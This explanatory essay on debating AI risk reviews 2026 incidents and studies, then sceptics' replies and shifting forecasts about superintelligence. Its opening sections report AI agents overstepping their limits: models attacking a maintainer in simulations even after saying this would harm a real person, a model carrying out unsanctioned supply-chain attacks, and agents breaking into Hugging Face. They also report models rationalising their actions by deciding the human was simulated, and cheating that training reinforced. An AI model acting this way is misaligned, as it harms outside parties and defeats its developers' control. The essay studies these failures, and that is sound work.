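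Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked every time, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

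The model often justified its actions on the grounds that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons for thinking so were often bad. For example, it took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues think this fits "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

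Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. For three of the six, this mismatch was no longer clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, behaved better, but perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test. Newer models don't always behave better. In simulations for AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

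So an AI system can deceive outsiders to finish a task without being asked, and a model's correct answer about right and wrong is weak evidence of how it will act. The incident does much less to support the claim that such a system could defeat humanity, since one careful programmer stopped this one. AISI does warn that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that people's vigilance stopped them when no technical barrier would have.

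### How sceptics read the incidents

In his account of the Hugging Face attack, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Marcus (2026) criticised the account in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, also criticised it. He accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that companies need to test them much more safely, but objected to Patel's language. His objection is fair, because the message boards were alarming enough already, and calling them civilisations invites an argument about the word.

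Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI hadn't restricted its agents properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that panicking observers accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are. But a logical path can still be dangerous, and many people worry precisely because breaking into another company can be a sensible way to finish a task. Suspicion of the industry is a good reason to look for other sources. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the OpenAI case independently, and AISI has no models to sell. A speaker can also present the facts of the incident without repeating OpenAI's description of it as a "warning shot" for the world.

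Marcus also blames OpenAI's managers. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives that nobody was monitoring the new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. Marcus adds that the "so-called rogue agents" do what people program them to do.

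Nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during training that contributed to its research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Marcus is close to the truth, because the agents did what their training rewarded. OpenAI didn't want that behaviour, and the general argument begins with this gap between what training rewards and what developers want.

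### Patel's change of mind

Patel has also changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. In December 2025 he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

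Patel gives much of the credit to mathematics. In 2023, he recalls, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is like mathematics in the relevant respect, because researchers can quickly measure whether a change has improved a model.

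The philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful new questions or discovering new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He adds that AI companies care more about improving their models than about developing new theories.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel responded to his critics' arguments one by one. He agreed that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and said GPT-6 couldn't do his video editor's job. One critic, Cindy Wu, had argued that most of the difficulty is in defining measures of progress that an AI can't game. Patel suggested a few, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

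Others still expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast three days later. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance that AI ability would explode and surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought even a 20% chance was high enough to need a serious plan.

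Patel had argued for more than a year that models lacked basic abilities to learn, so his change of mind is more informative than the same forecast from someone who had always made it. It is still testimony, and a speaker would do better to cite the mathematics. Because his forecast is about timing, it helps to answer a critic who thinks superintelligence is too distant to discuss, but not Steinberg, who wants to know what a superintelligence would do to us.

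### How replies go wrong

The blog post *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk* answers a left-wing writer who had dismissed the danger as science fiction. It rightly points out that nuclear war and five degrees of global warming can sound like science fiction too. But it relies on the worries of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and on surveys of experts. It quotes one survey that put the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, then tells readers to remember that the experts' figure for AI wiping us out is 10%, without explaining the difference. It also calls Robinson's view "idiotic", which was unlikely to persuade him.

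The heads of AI companies are especially awkward authorities to cite. Listeners may suspect a sales pitch, and a speaker who treats Sam Altman as an authority on the danger will find it hard to object when somebody quotes him on how well OpenAI can manage it. It is better to cite companies for what they know first-hand. OpenAI's report on its own agents is useful because the company admits to failures that outsiders couldn't easily have discovered.

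It is harder to notice oneself moving between levels of detail to escape a question, as the speaker with the tiny machines did. The remedy is to concede the lost point explicitly: "You've convinced me that those machines wouldn't work, and I don't have another way for the AI to kill everyone." The speaker can then defend whatever is left of the general argument, and the critic knows what they still disagree about.

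Not every critic is biased, and Nielsen calls it "too glib" to explain the disagreement by self-interest. Many people who fear extinction have given up the chance of a fortune to work on safety, and sceptics who hope to get rich from AI have an even stronger interest in staying alive. Barnett and colleagues do have a business interest in automation, but their complaint about evidence from today's models still needs an answer.
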